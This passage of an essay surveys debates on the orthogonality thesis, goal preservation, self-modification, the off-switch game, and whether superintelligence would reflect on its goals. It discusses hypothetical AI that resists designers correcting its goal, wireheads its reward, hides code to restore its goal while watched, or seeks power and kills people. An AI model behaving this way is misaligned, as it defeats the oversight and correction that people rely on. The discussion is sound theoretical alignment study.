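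This criticism doesn't refute Bostrom's thesis, Armstrong's restricted thesis or either of Yudkowsky's forms, because they all concern which agents could exist or how hard it would be to design them. It applies to anyone who uses one of them as a forecast. Armstrong didn't do this, and wrote that the thesis's relevance for designers is "mainly limited to a warning" that they can't rely on intelligence to produce good goals. That warning is enough to justify taking care, but it doesn't show how likely designers are to fail.

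### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

All of these versions assume that an agent's goals are separate from its intelligence, so that one could stay the same while the other changed. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questioned this assumption in 2024. She rejected both the strong form of orthogonality and the opposite view, which she called "diagonality", that final goals tend to converge on a single point as intelligence increases. Her alternative, the obliqueness thesis, is that as agents become more intelligent, their values tend to change, but without all becoming the same. On this view, agents don't divide neatly into values that stay fixed and beliefs that improve.

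Taylor starts from the fact that real agents have limited time and computing power. They can't calculate the expected utility of every option in a complicated world, so weak agents tend to have preferences that are far from consistent, and stronger ones tend to come closer to satisfying von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Intelligence therefore affects the form of an agent's preferences, but not necessarily their content, since the axioms are compatible with wanting almost anything. Yudkowsky had already replied similarly to a critic who raised the case of circular preferences, arguing that a capable paperclip maximizer remains possible even if capable agents can't have such preferences.

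She also argues that a change in an agent's beliefs can be offset by a change in its values, leaving its behaviour the same. Suppose a farmer thinks that a wet year and a dry year are equally likely. Rice will earn her 9 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, while barley will earn 3 in a wet year and 4 in a dry one. Rice has an expected value of 4.5 and barley 3.5, so she plants rice. Her neighbour thinks that a wet year is twice as likely as a dry one, but cares only half as much about what he earns in wet years. Rice scores 2/3 × 4.5 = 3 for him, and barley scores 2/3 × 1.5 + 1/3 × 4 = 2⅓. His scores are always two thirds of hers, so they will rank every crop the same way, and nobody could tell from what they plant how their beliefs and values differ.

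Leike and Hutter's frightened AIXI illustrates the same point. It wants only reward, but with a suitable fear of hell it will follow almost any course of action as if that were its goal. Taylor infers that if intelligence constrains beliefs, it probably constrains values too. She rightly regards this as one of her weaker arguments. The example of the farmers shows that an observer may be unable to separate beliefs from values, but an engineer who writes the two into different parts of a program knows which is which.

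Taylor's argument from changing concepts is harder to answer. People state their goals in terms of what they think exists. Suppose that in 1750 a chemist had built a machine to collect as much as possible of phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off. Once the machine discovered that burning things actually combine with oxygen, it would have to decide what its goal now meant. It might avoid oxygen, collect ash, or conclude that there was nothing left to do, and its original instructions wouldn't determine which. She suggests that even paperclips may be a natural category mainly for minds at about the human level. If a more intelligent agent had to do awkward extra work to fit an old goal to new concepts, some goals would suit high intelligence better than others, contrary to the strong form. A defender could reply that this difficulty is part of the goal itself, which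 the strong form already allows for. That reply would preserve the strong form but make it less informative, because we could no longer tell in advance which goals were tractable.

Taylor also uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It works like a betting market in which more and more programs trade on the answers. Over time the probabilities become more consistent with one another, even for statements that nobody can ever prove or disprove. If we added symbols for how good various outcomes are, the numbers assigned to them would also shift as the market ran, though different systems might not reach the same result. Researchers have no simple way to divide such a system into beliefs that learning improves and values that it leaves unchanged. Logical induction is only one model of limited reasoning,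 and an especially slow one. It shows that a reasoner need not have values separate from its beliefs, but other designs may well have them.

Taylor argues mainly against the strong form, though she thinks her claims also cast some doubt on the weak form. She does not argue that intelligent machines will converge on human morality, and she thinks it is impossible to align a superintelligence with human values as they now are. Her very rough guess is that values are only about three degrees away from moving in step with intelligence, though she admits that it is unclear what such a number would measure.

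The no-reflection claim depends largely on how an agent's values change. Taylor observes that people who think harder about ethics often notice that two cases they had treated differently are alike, and revise what they care about. This is evaluative reflection, or something very close to it. The phlogiston machine has to reinterpret its goal before it can act, but it can do so by looking for the nearest equivalent in the new chemistry, without asking whether phlogiston was worth collecting.

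## Whether an agent that can change its goals would do so, 2008 to 2020

Taylor expects an agent's values to shift as it becomes more intelligent. Omohundro had argued in 2008 that almost every system able to improve itself would protect its utility function from modification. This argument, which Bostrom built on in 2012, is the main reason to expect that a capable paperclip maximizer would keep maximizing paperclips.

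### Scoring a new goal by the old one

Omohundro treats a change to one's own software as an action like any other, but one with unusually large effects. A faster algorithm improves everything the agent does afterwards. A small change to its goals could spoil everything it does afterwards, judged by the goals it has now. The argument that it would keep its goals has five steps:

1. An agent chooses the action whose expected outcome scores highest on its present utility function.
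2. Replacing that utility function is one of the actions open to it.
3. If it makes the replacement, its future self will pursue the new goal.
4. A future spent on the new goal will usually score lower, on the present utility function, than a future spent on the present goal.
5. So the agent will usually decide against the replacement.

Suppose a paperclip maximizer could rewrite itself to protect forests. It predicts that it will make a million paperclips if it keeps its goal, but only a thousand if it switches, because it will then spend most of its time planting trees. The agent makes this choice while it still counts only paperclips, so it keeps its goal, even though switching might save ten million trees and an agent that already cared about forests would welcome that. It would switch only if doing so also brought in more than 999,000 extra paperclips from elsewhere.

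*Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives Yudkowsky's well-known illustration of the argument. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi knows what the pill does and expects that he would murder people if he took it. He doesn't want people to be murdered, so he refuses.

The example is persuasive partly because readers approve of Gandhi's goal. But Gandhi can refuse the pill without asking whether his goal is good, and so can a contented murderer who is offered a pill that would make him gentle. The murderer has the same kind of reason to refuse, since he would expect fewer murders if he took it.

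Arbital distinguishes wanting stable preferences from being able to keep them. An agent will want them if it chooses actions by their consequences and understands how its own code affects the world. It also needs skill to keep them while improving itself. A clumsy agent might change its goals by accident while trying to speed up its memory, or might avoid improving itself until it knew how to do so safely.

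Bostrom considers goal preservation more fundamental, in a sense, than survival. People tend to assume the reverse because survival is usually one of their final goals. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular machine it runs on. A paperclip maximizer that deleted itself after making a better copy with the same goal would have gained by its own standards.

Bostrom also has reservations about Omohundro's word "drive", because it suggests an urge that willpower has to resist. He points out that most adults have good reason to fill out a tax return, but nobody would normally say they have a drive to do it. An agent's reason to preserve its goals is similar, and other reasons can outweigh it. Tarsney likewise says only that a rational paperclip maximizer would want to prevent tampering with its goals "by default".

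### How the agent judges the future

The argument assumes that the agent judges the future by its present goal. Omohundro recognized that the agent's behaviour depends heavily on how its builders write that goal down. A chess robot, for example, will have an internal register that counts its wins. If its goal is to make the number in that register as large as possible, it can raise the number without playing chess. Researchers call this "wireheading", after experiments in which rats with wires in their brains' pleasure centres kept pressing a button and refused food. Omohundro thought builders could avoid the problem by stating the goal in terms of what should happen in the world.

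Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, examined the assumption formally. In one of their models, an agent chooses at every step both an action in the world and the utility function it will use at the next step. It can make any change to itself at any time, which exaggerates what a real machine could do but makes the model a severe test. They compared three kinds of agent:

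- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it changes about itself.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, and correctly predicts how a change would affect its later actions.

To see the difference, suppose a machine scores each day between 0 and 1 according to how many paperclips it makes, and each day counts nine tenths as much as the day before. At its normal rate it earns 0.6 a day. It could install a new utility function that gives 1 whatever happens, after which it would stop making paperclips. A constant daily score adds up to ten times that score, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on approaches 10. Counting from the day after the decision, the agents score their options as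 follows:

| | Keep the present goal | Install the goal that is always satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic agent | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant agent | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic agent | 6 | 0 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that changing its goals is always an optimal policy for the hedonistic agent. They give the example of a machine that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command setting its own utility to 1 permanently. After that, it only needs to stop anyone from changing the setting back. In the worst case, it would care only about surviving to enjoy its false success, though it might also not mind if someone switched it off.

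The ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself, so it might switch or damage its own circuits without seeing that this matters. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its goal. If it starts out acting optimally, every later version it chooses will also act optimally by the original utility function, at least in the situations it actually reaches. It can still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for instance to run faster.

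Everitt and colleagues conclude that Omohundro's argument works only for an agent that can foresee the effects of changing itself and judges them by its present utility function. They admit that the realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", since they defined the agent to value the future by expected utility under its original goal. Their comparison of the three agents is more informative than the theorem, because designers who overlooked self-modification would probably build one of the other two, and neither has a reason to preserve its goals.

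The result also has limits that matter for safety. The realistic chess player won't rewrite its utility function, but it might rewrite the chess program to report a win after every game. And because the realistic agent protects its goal, it will resist if its designers try to correct a goal they specified badly.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) say in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that if an agent wireheads, raising the number in its own memory instead of making paperclips, then we were wrong about its final goal and it wanted a high number all along. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a paperclip maximizer couldn't rise above its narrow outlook and see that ecosystems matter more, Häggström similarly replied that an agent that did so must have had a more complicated goal, such as making paperclips until it found something worthier to do.

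Some agents that abandon a goal may never have held it as a final goal. But if we say this of every agent that abandons a goal, goal preservation becomes true by definition. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by specifying the agent's utility function and how it judges the future separately, before the agent acts. In their model, an agent can have paperclips as its present goal and still abandon that goal.

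### Is it irrational to let a goal go?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) raise a different objection in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that an agent that abandons its goal isn't instrumentally irrational, because it never fails to take the means to a goal while it has that goal. They don't predict that machines will abandon their goals.

In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a critic tests this with a simplified version of one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button, but she doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, as her goal requires, and stops on the second, when she no longer wants a blue wall. The critic argues that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be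 blue then and knowingly gives up something she needs to get it.

The disagreement is partly about what instrumental rationality requires. If it requires only that an agent's means fit its ends, Marian can satisfy it by dropping the end, as the burglar could by giving up the burglary. Maximizing expected utility requires more. On the first day Marian prefers a finished wall to an unfinished one, and pressing the button leads to the finished wall, so she must press it to maximize expected utility. The objection therefore weakens the claim that every instrumentally rational agent must keep its goals, but an agent of the kind Everitt and colleagues call realistic would still keep them.

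### When changing a goal serves that goal

Even a realistic agent will change its goal if doing so would better serve its current goal. Miller and colleagues argue that changing only its behaviour may not be enough, because other agents may respond to the goal itself as well as to the behaviour. For example, an agent that wants paperclips could act like a protector of forests while still wanting paperclips, but others might treat it differently if it actually wanted to protect forests. Miller and colleagues expect most changes to occur when an agent depends on how others treat it and those others can at least partly observe what it wants.

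Bostrom lists four kinds of exception to goal preservation. The first is signalling. A machine that nobody trusts to keep its side of a bargain will miss good deals, so it might adopt keeping its word as a final goal and let others verify the change. Second, others may have preferences about its goals, which gives it a reason to satisfy or frustrate them. Third, it may have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Fourth, storing part of a utility function can use memory that would be more valuable for something else. Suppose a clause about purple paperclips takes up memory that could otherwise yield five more paperclips. The clause has a one in a thousand chance of ever affecting a decision, and would then gain the agent a thousand paperclips. Because the clause yields only one paperclip on average, the agent deletes it.

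Omohundro's oddest exception is an agent whose utility is the length of time that its stored utility function equals zero. It can do well only by overwriting its own goal. A more realistic case, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is an agent that makes itself want revenge, even when revenge would do it great harm, in order to deter attacks. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) adds cases in which the agent is in a weak position. A machine that had become very poor might accept payment to care about a company's products, and one that had lost a war might let the victors alter its goals if the alternative was destruction.

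Häggström gives an example that he also uses in his reply to Müller and Cannon. A more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems kidnaps a paperclip maximizer and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the maximizer refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the maximizer obeys, the captor will create and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as big as Sweden's highest mountain, Kebnekaise. The maximizer can't pretend to have changed its goal, because the captor can read its source code.

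If the paperclip maximizer believes its captor, it scores obeying at 10^17 and refusing at 0, so it rewrites its goal. It doesn't need to trust its captor much. Suppose it could still make a million paperclips after refusing, and obeying would yield none if the captor broke its promise. Obeying would score higher as long as the captor had more than one chance in a hundred billion of keeping its promise.

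Häggström notes that the example works under the two classical theories of rational decision, causal and evidential decision theory, but apparently not under a newer one called functional decision theory. The newer theory is motivated partly by the idea that others have less reason to blackmail an agent known to refuse. Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent could get the same protection by changing its goals in advance. It might publicly make itself hate giving in to threats so much that threatening it would be pointless. But threats are difficult to define, because an agent that refused every demand backed by a penalty might also refuse to pay for its coffee.

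Their other cases show how hard it is to predict which goals an agent would adopt. In one, two agents have to divide $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. An agent that has made itself detest any share below $80 will probably get $80, unless the other agent has done the same, in which case both get nothing. In another, a paperclip maximizer that expects to meet enemies might make itself loathe green paperclips. Its enemies would then produce green paperclips to hurt it, which would increase the number of paperclips, as it originally wanted.

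Honesty isn't always a good goal to adopt either. Suppose an agent is defending a castle that is equally likely to turn out strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong will leave it alone. One who knows it is weak will destroy it, and the defender will lose 100. An attacker who is unsure will raid the surrounding fields, and the defender will lose 10. If the attacker knows that the defender is willing to lie, nothing the defender says will convince the attacker, so the defender loses 10. If the defender cannot lie, it will announce its strength whenever the castle is strong, so the attacker will interpret silence as weakness. The defender then loses 100 half the time, or 50 on average.

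A series of changes can also leave an agent with a goal that it would originally have hated. Suppose a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance and agree to value both products equally. They then meet a third machine that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The first machine is now opposed to paperclips, even though each change scored well by the goal it had at the time. Miller and colleagues suggest that its first change should have included a strong aversion to any later change that would score badly by its original goal.

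A machine might want to change its goal only while others were watching, and could hide a virus near its code to restore the old goal later. But once its goal had changed, it would want to keep the new one for the same reason it had wanted to keep the old one, so it would spend resources searching for the virus.

Miller and colleagues conclude that intelligence and goals are not fully independent, since more intelligent agents would understand game theory better and adjust their goals accordingly. They present this as a counterexample to what they call the strong orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any goal is compatible with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment. Yudkowsky's strong form is a different claim, about how hard agents are to design. Miller and colleagues accept the weaker claim that each such combination is possible in some environment. For example,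 an agent far more powerful than everyone around it would have little reason to change its goals. But if many equally advanced machines were struggling to survive, they think competition might push all the survivors towards nearly the same goal.

The kidnapped machine gives up its only final goal without judging whether ecosystems are worth preserving, just as the free machine kept that goal without judging whether paperclips are worth making. So even a deliberate change of final goals is not evidence that an agent has considered what its goals are worth.

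Human changes of goal are harder to fit into this scheme. Bostrom's example is someone who decides to have a child and predicts that they will come to love it for its own sake, though they don't particularly like children now. He suggests that they may already want to become someone who cares for another, or to experience being a parent. Either way, an existing goal supports the new one. But a prospective parent might simply judge that this love would be worth having, and a Humean would then need to show that this judgement is just another desire.

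### Agents unsure what their goal is

All these agents know their present goal and use it to assess a change. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed building machines that pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. Wright and Sparks (2023) explain in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* that Russell objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify an objective and a machine optimizes for it. He objects because people, like King Midas, are likely to state their wishes badly.

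Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, studied a simple version of this idea in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell a person what it plans to do and let her switch it off. It aims to maximize her utility, but only she knows how much the planned act is worth to her.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the act is worth 10 to her and a 0.4 chance that it is worth −20. Asking her first would take time and annoy her, a loss of 1. She will allow the act if it is good for her and stop it if it is bad.

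- Acting at once scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Doing nothing scores 0.
- Asking first scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 = 5.

The robot therefore asks, and leaves its off switch alone. In the original game, asking does not itself make the person worse off, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if she chooses rationally, asking is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the act could turn out either good or bad for her, because her decision gives the robot information. If she switches it off, it learns that the act would have made her worse off, which it could not learn from being disabled by lightning.

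The robot loses its reason to ask as it becomes more certain that the act is good. If it puts the chance at 0.95, acting and asking both score 8.5. At 0.99, acting scores 9.7 and asking 8.9, so it acts without asking her. In the original example, if she gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time, asking scores 0.6 × 0.75 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.25 × (−20) − 1 = 1.5, which is still the best option. If she is wrong more than about 36 per cent of the time, the robot does better to do nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch.

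This robot reflects on its goals only to work out what they are, like a machine that is unsure whether bent paperclips count. It never evaluates whether the person's wishes are worth fulfilling. This is especially clear in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), where the robot's objective throughout is to maximize the person's utility function, and "Nature" selects the unknown value of the act according to fixed probabilities. The robot is in much the same position as the walker who doesn't know whether it will rain. If the person wanted something cruel, the robot would learn this and help her do it.

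The robot also has a reason to preserve its goal. It would normally refuse an offer to make it care about paperclips instead, because it would then do less for the person it serves. In the off-switch game, learning changes the robot's beliefs about what she wants, but its instruction to do what she wants stays the same. Everitt and colleagues warn that if designers instead built a machine whose utility function changed as it learned, a realistic agent would want to modify itself so that it stopped learning and kept its original utility function.

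Wright and Sparks think Russell's proposal improves on the standard model, but object that its use of uncertainty is "ad hoc" and that Russell leaves unclear what kind of uncertainty the machine needs. Suppose a man asks a machine to move his savings into a friend's restaurant. The machine might be unsure whether he means all of his savings, whether he would still want to invest after seeing the accounts, or whether investing is good when his children depend on the money. Asking him would settle the first question. He may answer the second wrongly, because it is about what he would want if he knew more. The third is a question of value, and he can't settle it just by saying yes.

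Within the game, the kind of uncertainty is clear because the robot doesn't know a number that the person knows. The criticism applies when designers extend the game to real people, who often don't know what they want or want bad things. Wright and Sparks propose that machines reason about which ends are good and respond to the reasons for adopting them. They argue that this would explain why a machine should be uncertain, and about what.

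A machine trying to find out what is good would engage in evaluative reflection, but it might be harder to switch off. Russell's robot defers to a person because she is the best authority on her own preferences. The machine trying to find out what is good would have the same reason to defer only if it thought people were better judges of what is good than it was.

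## The objection that general intelligence includes reflection on goals, 2021 to 2025

In 2021 Müller and Cannon argued that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity's survival would be able to question its own goals, an ability it would need in order to find out what was good. They concluded that one can't use the orthogonality thesis to show that such a machine is dangerous, because the thesis holds only for a narrower kind of intelligence.

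### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon begin with a remark that the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. Good imagined a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. From later writers who took up this idea, they reconstruct what they regard as the standard argument that AI is an "existential risk", meaning that it could lead to human extinction:

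1. People may well create superintelligent AI, and it would be out of their control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

Müller and Cannon call the first premise the singularity claim. The second premise is the orthogonality thesis without Bostrom's hedges. They think both premises are true if we interpret them charitably, but that "intelligence" then means something different in each.

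In the first premise, superintelligence means more of the general intelligence that people have. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The second premise concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. An argument that changes the meaning of a word between premises is invalid even if the premises are true. For example, someone with a good hand will probably win at poker, and a surgeon needs a good hand, but it doesn't follow that surgeons will probably win at poker.

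Using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout the argument would remove the ambiguity, but Müller and Cannon argue that it would also make one of the premises doubtful. If the word means general intelligence, the second premise is doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a more capable general intelligence presumably could too. If it means instrumental intelligence, the first premise is doubtful, because a system that never looks beyond its assigned task seems unlikely to escape human control.

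They also consider the suggestion that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. They answer that the thesis would then be true of only one part of a superintelligent mind. This is logically correct. Even if any level of chess skill can go with any goal, it doesn't follow that chess skill together with a working conscience can go with any goal.

Häggström replies that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. A machine would be hard to control because it was good at predicting and persuading people, making plans and building things, all of which are ways to achieve goals. If he is right, the argument uses "intelligence" in the same sense in both premises. The dispute is then about whether these skills can be broad enough to make a machine dangerous without also leading it to question its goals.

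Müller and Cannon also made the first premise stronger than it needs to be. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader pointed out that most people who worry about superintelligence think only that it *could* escape human control. Müller and Cannon agreed that the argument might not require the stronger claim.

### Looking beyond the board

The program AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It plays both better than any human, yet nobody expects it to take over the world. Müller and Cannon ask what such a program lacks. More skill at chess would not make it dangerous, because it has no information about the world outside the board, including what the pieces look like.

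Omohundro had described a more worrying chess computer, which is told to play as well as possible. After improving itself for some time, it works out that it would play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity. Müller and Cannon add that it might go on to study its opponents' psychology, or decide that the safest plan is to kill everybody. It can form such plans only if it can reason about things other than chess.

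They call the range of things that an agent treats as relevant its "frame", a word taken from the frame problem, the long-standing difficulty of specifying what an AI system should take into account in a situation. They argue that moving between narrower and wider frames is an important feature of general intelligence, and they quote Douglas Hofstadter's remark that intelligence can "jump out of the task" it is performing. Their main illustration compares a foot soldier with a general. The soldier's problem is how to carry out his orders well, and it stays much the same throughout the battle, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is because changes on the battlefield alter what matters. They say that calling both of them problem solvers hides this difference.

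Müller and Cannon also describe an adult playing chess with a young child. She may let the child win because she sees that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it. She may also stop playing because she feels obliged to do something more important.

These examples combine two kinds of change. An agent can widen its frame by considering more facts, or it can change the standard by which it judges outcomes. The general considers more facts than the soldier, but she still judges her decisions by whether they help to win the war. The adult probably wanted a pleasant afternoon from the start and tried to win only while that made the game fun, although she seems to change her standard from winning to enjoyment. One reader suggested that a different parent could consider the same facts and play as hard as possible, to teach the child that the world is tough. A parent can't work out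 which lesson matters more just by considering more facts.

The adult who leaves the game for something more important is a harder case. Suppose she hears a neighbour call for help. A Humean would say she cared about her neighbour all along and has just learned a fact that makes this concern urgent. Someone who thinks reason can judge ends would say she has recognized a better goal. Both accounts fit her behaviour, so the example can't show which is right.

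Müller and Cannon then ask why a machine that could discover so much about what is relevant would stop before discovering that reflecting on its goals is relevant. They say any such stopping point seems arbitrary. But a thing is relevant only to some purpose. Electricity is relevant to the chess computer because the computer loses games without it. Whether chess is worth playing is not relevant, because neither answer would help the computer win. The stopping point is therefore not arbitrary for an agent with a fixed goal.

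They could reply that this assumes the agent judges relevance only by its present goal, and that people don't seem to be so limited. Even if that's true of people, it doesn't show that the chess computer needs our wider sense of relevance to become dangerous. It could plan every step of securing electricity by working out what would help it win.

### What a Go-playing superintelligence could think

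Müller and Cannon imagine "AlphaGo+++", a vastly improved Go program that maximizes expected utility. They list fourteen thoughts it might have, of which people who accept the standard argument supposedly expect only the first four: that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, that dominating the world would help it achieve its goals, and that killing everyone would improve its chances.

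The other ten thoughts are supposedly beyond it. They include the thoughts that it would be more honourable to win by superior play than by bribery, that world domination might cause suffering and violate people's rights, and that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal. Others are that some things are more important than winning at Go and that some goals are better than others. Müller and Cannon doubt that any form of intelligence could be general enough to produce the first four thoughts and still exclude the rest.

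Häggström answers that a thought is weakly accessible to an agent that can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible to an agent that can also conclude that it is true. In his example, a more intelligent agent can consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese just as easily as a less intelligent one, but is less likely to accept it. Greater intelligence therefore makes false claims less accessible in the strong sense.

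Häggström argues that all fourteen thoughts are weakly accessible to a superintelligence because it can think about anything that people can. Whether they are strongly accessible depends on whether they are true, which depends on what words like "utility" and "better" mean. For a machine that cares only about winning at Go, an outcome has negative utility if it involves fewer wins. Killing all humans, other things being equal, would not change the number of wins, so the claim that it has negative utility is false. Häggström concludes that the machine would reject this claim because it is intelligent, not because its intelligence is limited.

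A comparison of four of the thoughts, in slightly simpler wording, shows how much depends on the standard:

| Thought | Judged by games of Go won | Judged by human welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Killing all humans is bad, other things being equal | False | True |
| Some things matter more than my winning at Go | False | True |
| Some goals are better than others | True | True |
| World domination may make people suffer | True | True |

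The third thought is true by both standards, but for different reasons. A machine that wants to win at Go will probably win more games than one that wants to grow roses, so by the first standard wanting to win is the better goal. The fourth is a factual claim, so its truth doesn't depend on which standard the machine uses.

Häggström makes the machine's outlook narrower than he needs to. It could learn what people mean by "bad" and agree that killing everyone is bad in that sense, just as a footballer who has taken a bribe to lose a match knows that an own goal is bad for his team. The machine could probably accept most of the ten thoughts, as people mean them, without changing what it does. A reader made a similar point to Müller and Cannon, saying that an AI might work out that its plans were immoral and still carry them out. The orthogonality thesis allows for this, the reader argued,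 because it is about goals and not ethical beliefs.

Another reader described a situation in which an ordinary person would think much as AlphaGo+++ is supposed to. A woman discovers that everyone she loves is in a secret prison, and that the people around her are simulations without feelings. She is playing white in a game of Go, and her loved ones will go free if white wins but be tortured forever if black wins. She would gladly bribe her opponent, take great care to stay alive, and seek any power that might help. She would keep promises to the simulated people only to protect her reputation. Nobody would think she had lost her ability to reason about ethics.

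The example shows that a planner can be single-minded without any gap in its understanding. But the woman wants to win so that she can save people, which she could defend as an excellent reason, while AlphaGo+++ wants to win for the sake of winning. The example therefore doesn't rule out that a mind with her abilities would lose interest in Go if it had no further reason to play.

A third reader offered AIXI as an example of an extremely intelligent agent whose goal never becomes unstable. Müller and Cannon replied that AIXI cannot reason about its goals, so it is not evidence about whether a goal would survive such reasoning. This is fair, but it also makes AIXI an example of great instrumental intelligence without reflection on goals. They accept that such intelligence is possible in principle and doubt only that anything so limited could be an existential risk.

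### Four ways out

If "intelligence" means general intelligence, someone who accepts the thesis has to explain why reflection wouldn't lead a superintelligence to give up a bad goal. Müller and Cannon list four possible explanations:

- It would be unable to reflect on its goals.
- It would be able to reflect on them but would not do so.
- It would reflect on its goals but never revise them.
- It would revise its goals but not act on the new ones.

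They object that each of these conflicts with the fact that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. They say that someone brought up to count grains of sand could think about this goal and change it.

Häggström rejects the first explanation because people can reason about goals, and a superintelligence by definition exceeds people in virtually every domain of interest. He also rejects the fourth, because in AI research a system's goal is whatever it acts to achieve, so a system that acted on its old goal would still have that goal. His reason for rejecting the fourth depends partly on this choice of definition. We ordinarily say that a smoker who has decided to quit has a new goal even if she lights a cigarette the next morning. Häggström would have to say that her final goals had not changed, or that another goal was stronger.

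He thinks the second explanation may sometimes be right, because it is unclear how often a superintelligence would examine its final goals. Timing also matters, because a machine that eventually reflects on its goals can still do irreparable harm first. One reader joked that a machine might destroy all life, fill the galaxies with computers and spend thirty million years proving theorems about Go before it realized that Go didn't matter.

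Häggström relies mainly on the third explanation, because a machine would judge any new goal by the one it already has. He allows for exceptions, such as the bargains and threats that Miller and colleagues describe. He also admits that his reply to the biologist Lindenfors is partly circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which his opponents may dispute.

People do revise their goals, but this damages the thesis less than Müller and Cannon suggest. The thesis implies only that an intelligent agent with a given goal could exist, so to refute it they would need to show that every general intelligence above some level revises its bad goals. Human beings provide little support for this. A reader imagined an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become more and more intelligent. Each might keep preferring his own country, because his loyalty came from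 his upbringing and not from a mistake in reasoning.

A clever person can also use reflection to defend what he already wants, and more intelligence would then give him better excuses. Müller and Cannon say that the orthogonality thesis would need "very substantial new arguments" to be credible for general intelligence, though they do not claim to have proved that a superintelligence could never use reflection this way. Their request for evidence is reasonable when someone uses the thesis to predict what a real machine will do, but excessive when someone claims only that a machine with a bad goal is possible.

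Müller and Cannon also consider two assumptions that could save the standard argument. The first is relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other, so that reflecting on goals can't lead anywhere. The orthogonality thesis doesn't itself need this assumption. Müller and Cannon object that, under relativism, people who warn about AI would have to say that human extinction is bad only by their own ethics, and couldn't even discuss the matter with anyone who disagrees. Häggström calls this a straw man. He is highly sceptical of objective moral truths, but says he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost every day.

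The second assumption is that a machine could have moral insight without being motivated to act on it. Müller and Cannon say that anyone who assumes this no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. They also ask whether a superintelligence without any motivation is possible, and whether it would be dangerous. But a machine can lack moral motivation and still be strongly motivated to do something else. AlphaGo+++, for example, would be strongly motivated to win even though it had no interest in keeping its promises.

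### Having the ability but not the motive

Dung treats moral insight without moral motivation as one of the possibilities the orthogonality thesis allows, not as an extra assumption that replaces it. In his 2024 reply he grants that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at answering questions about what it ought to do, and might write excellent papers on ethics. If its only final goal were to make paperclips, it would still have no motive to act on its answers, and normally none to change its goal to fit them.

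Dung therefore grants nearly everything that Müller and Cannon say about ability. He describes the idea behind the thesis as being that a superintelligence "might not want to reflect on its final goals". The same distinction between ability and desire applies to people. A retired judge may be very good at reviewing every decision she ever made, but she won't do it if she doesn't care what she would find.

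Dung also discusses an argument by the philosopher Peter Railton that ties intelligence more closely to morality. Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other. As evidence, he cites psychopaths, who have some cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. If the two kinds of learning develop together, engineers might not be able to remove a machine's moral responsiveness without seriously damaging its ability to solve problems.

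Railton does not claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral, so his view is compatible with the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom worded it. Dung admits that it conflicts with the spirit of the thesis, since it suggests that a superintelligence would very probably have good goals. He replies that Railton's argument is about abilities and leaves motives open. Whether this reply succeeds depends on what Railton means by "responding" to moral considerations. A torturer responds accurately to pain when he uses it to decide where to press next, and Dung's reply succeeds if Railton means only this kind of sensitivity. But if Railton means that a child learns what other people feel partly by caring about it, then the child's motives help to develop her abilities, and the two may be hard to separate afterwards. The evidence about psychopaths fits both interpretations.

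Dung also has to explain why people regularly revise their final goals if a superintelligence would not. One of his two possible answers is that we could regard people's final goals as basic biological drives, such as eating and breathing. People don't revise these goals, so on this view they would be no different from a machine that never revises its goal of making paperclips.

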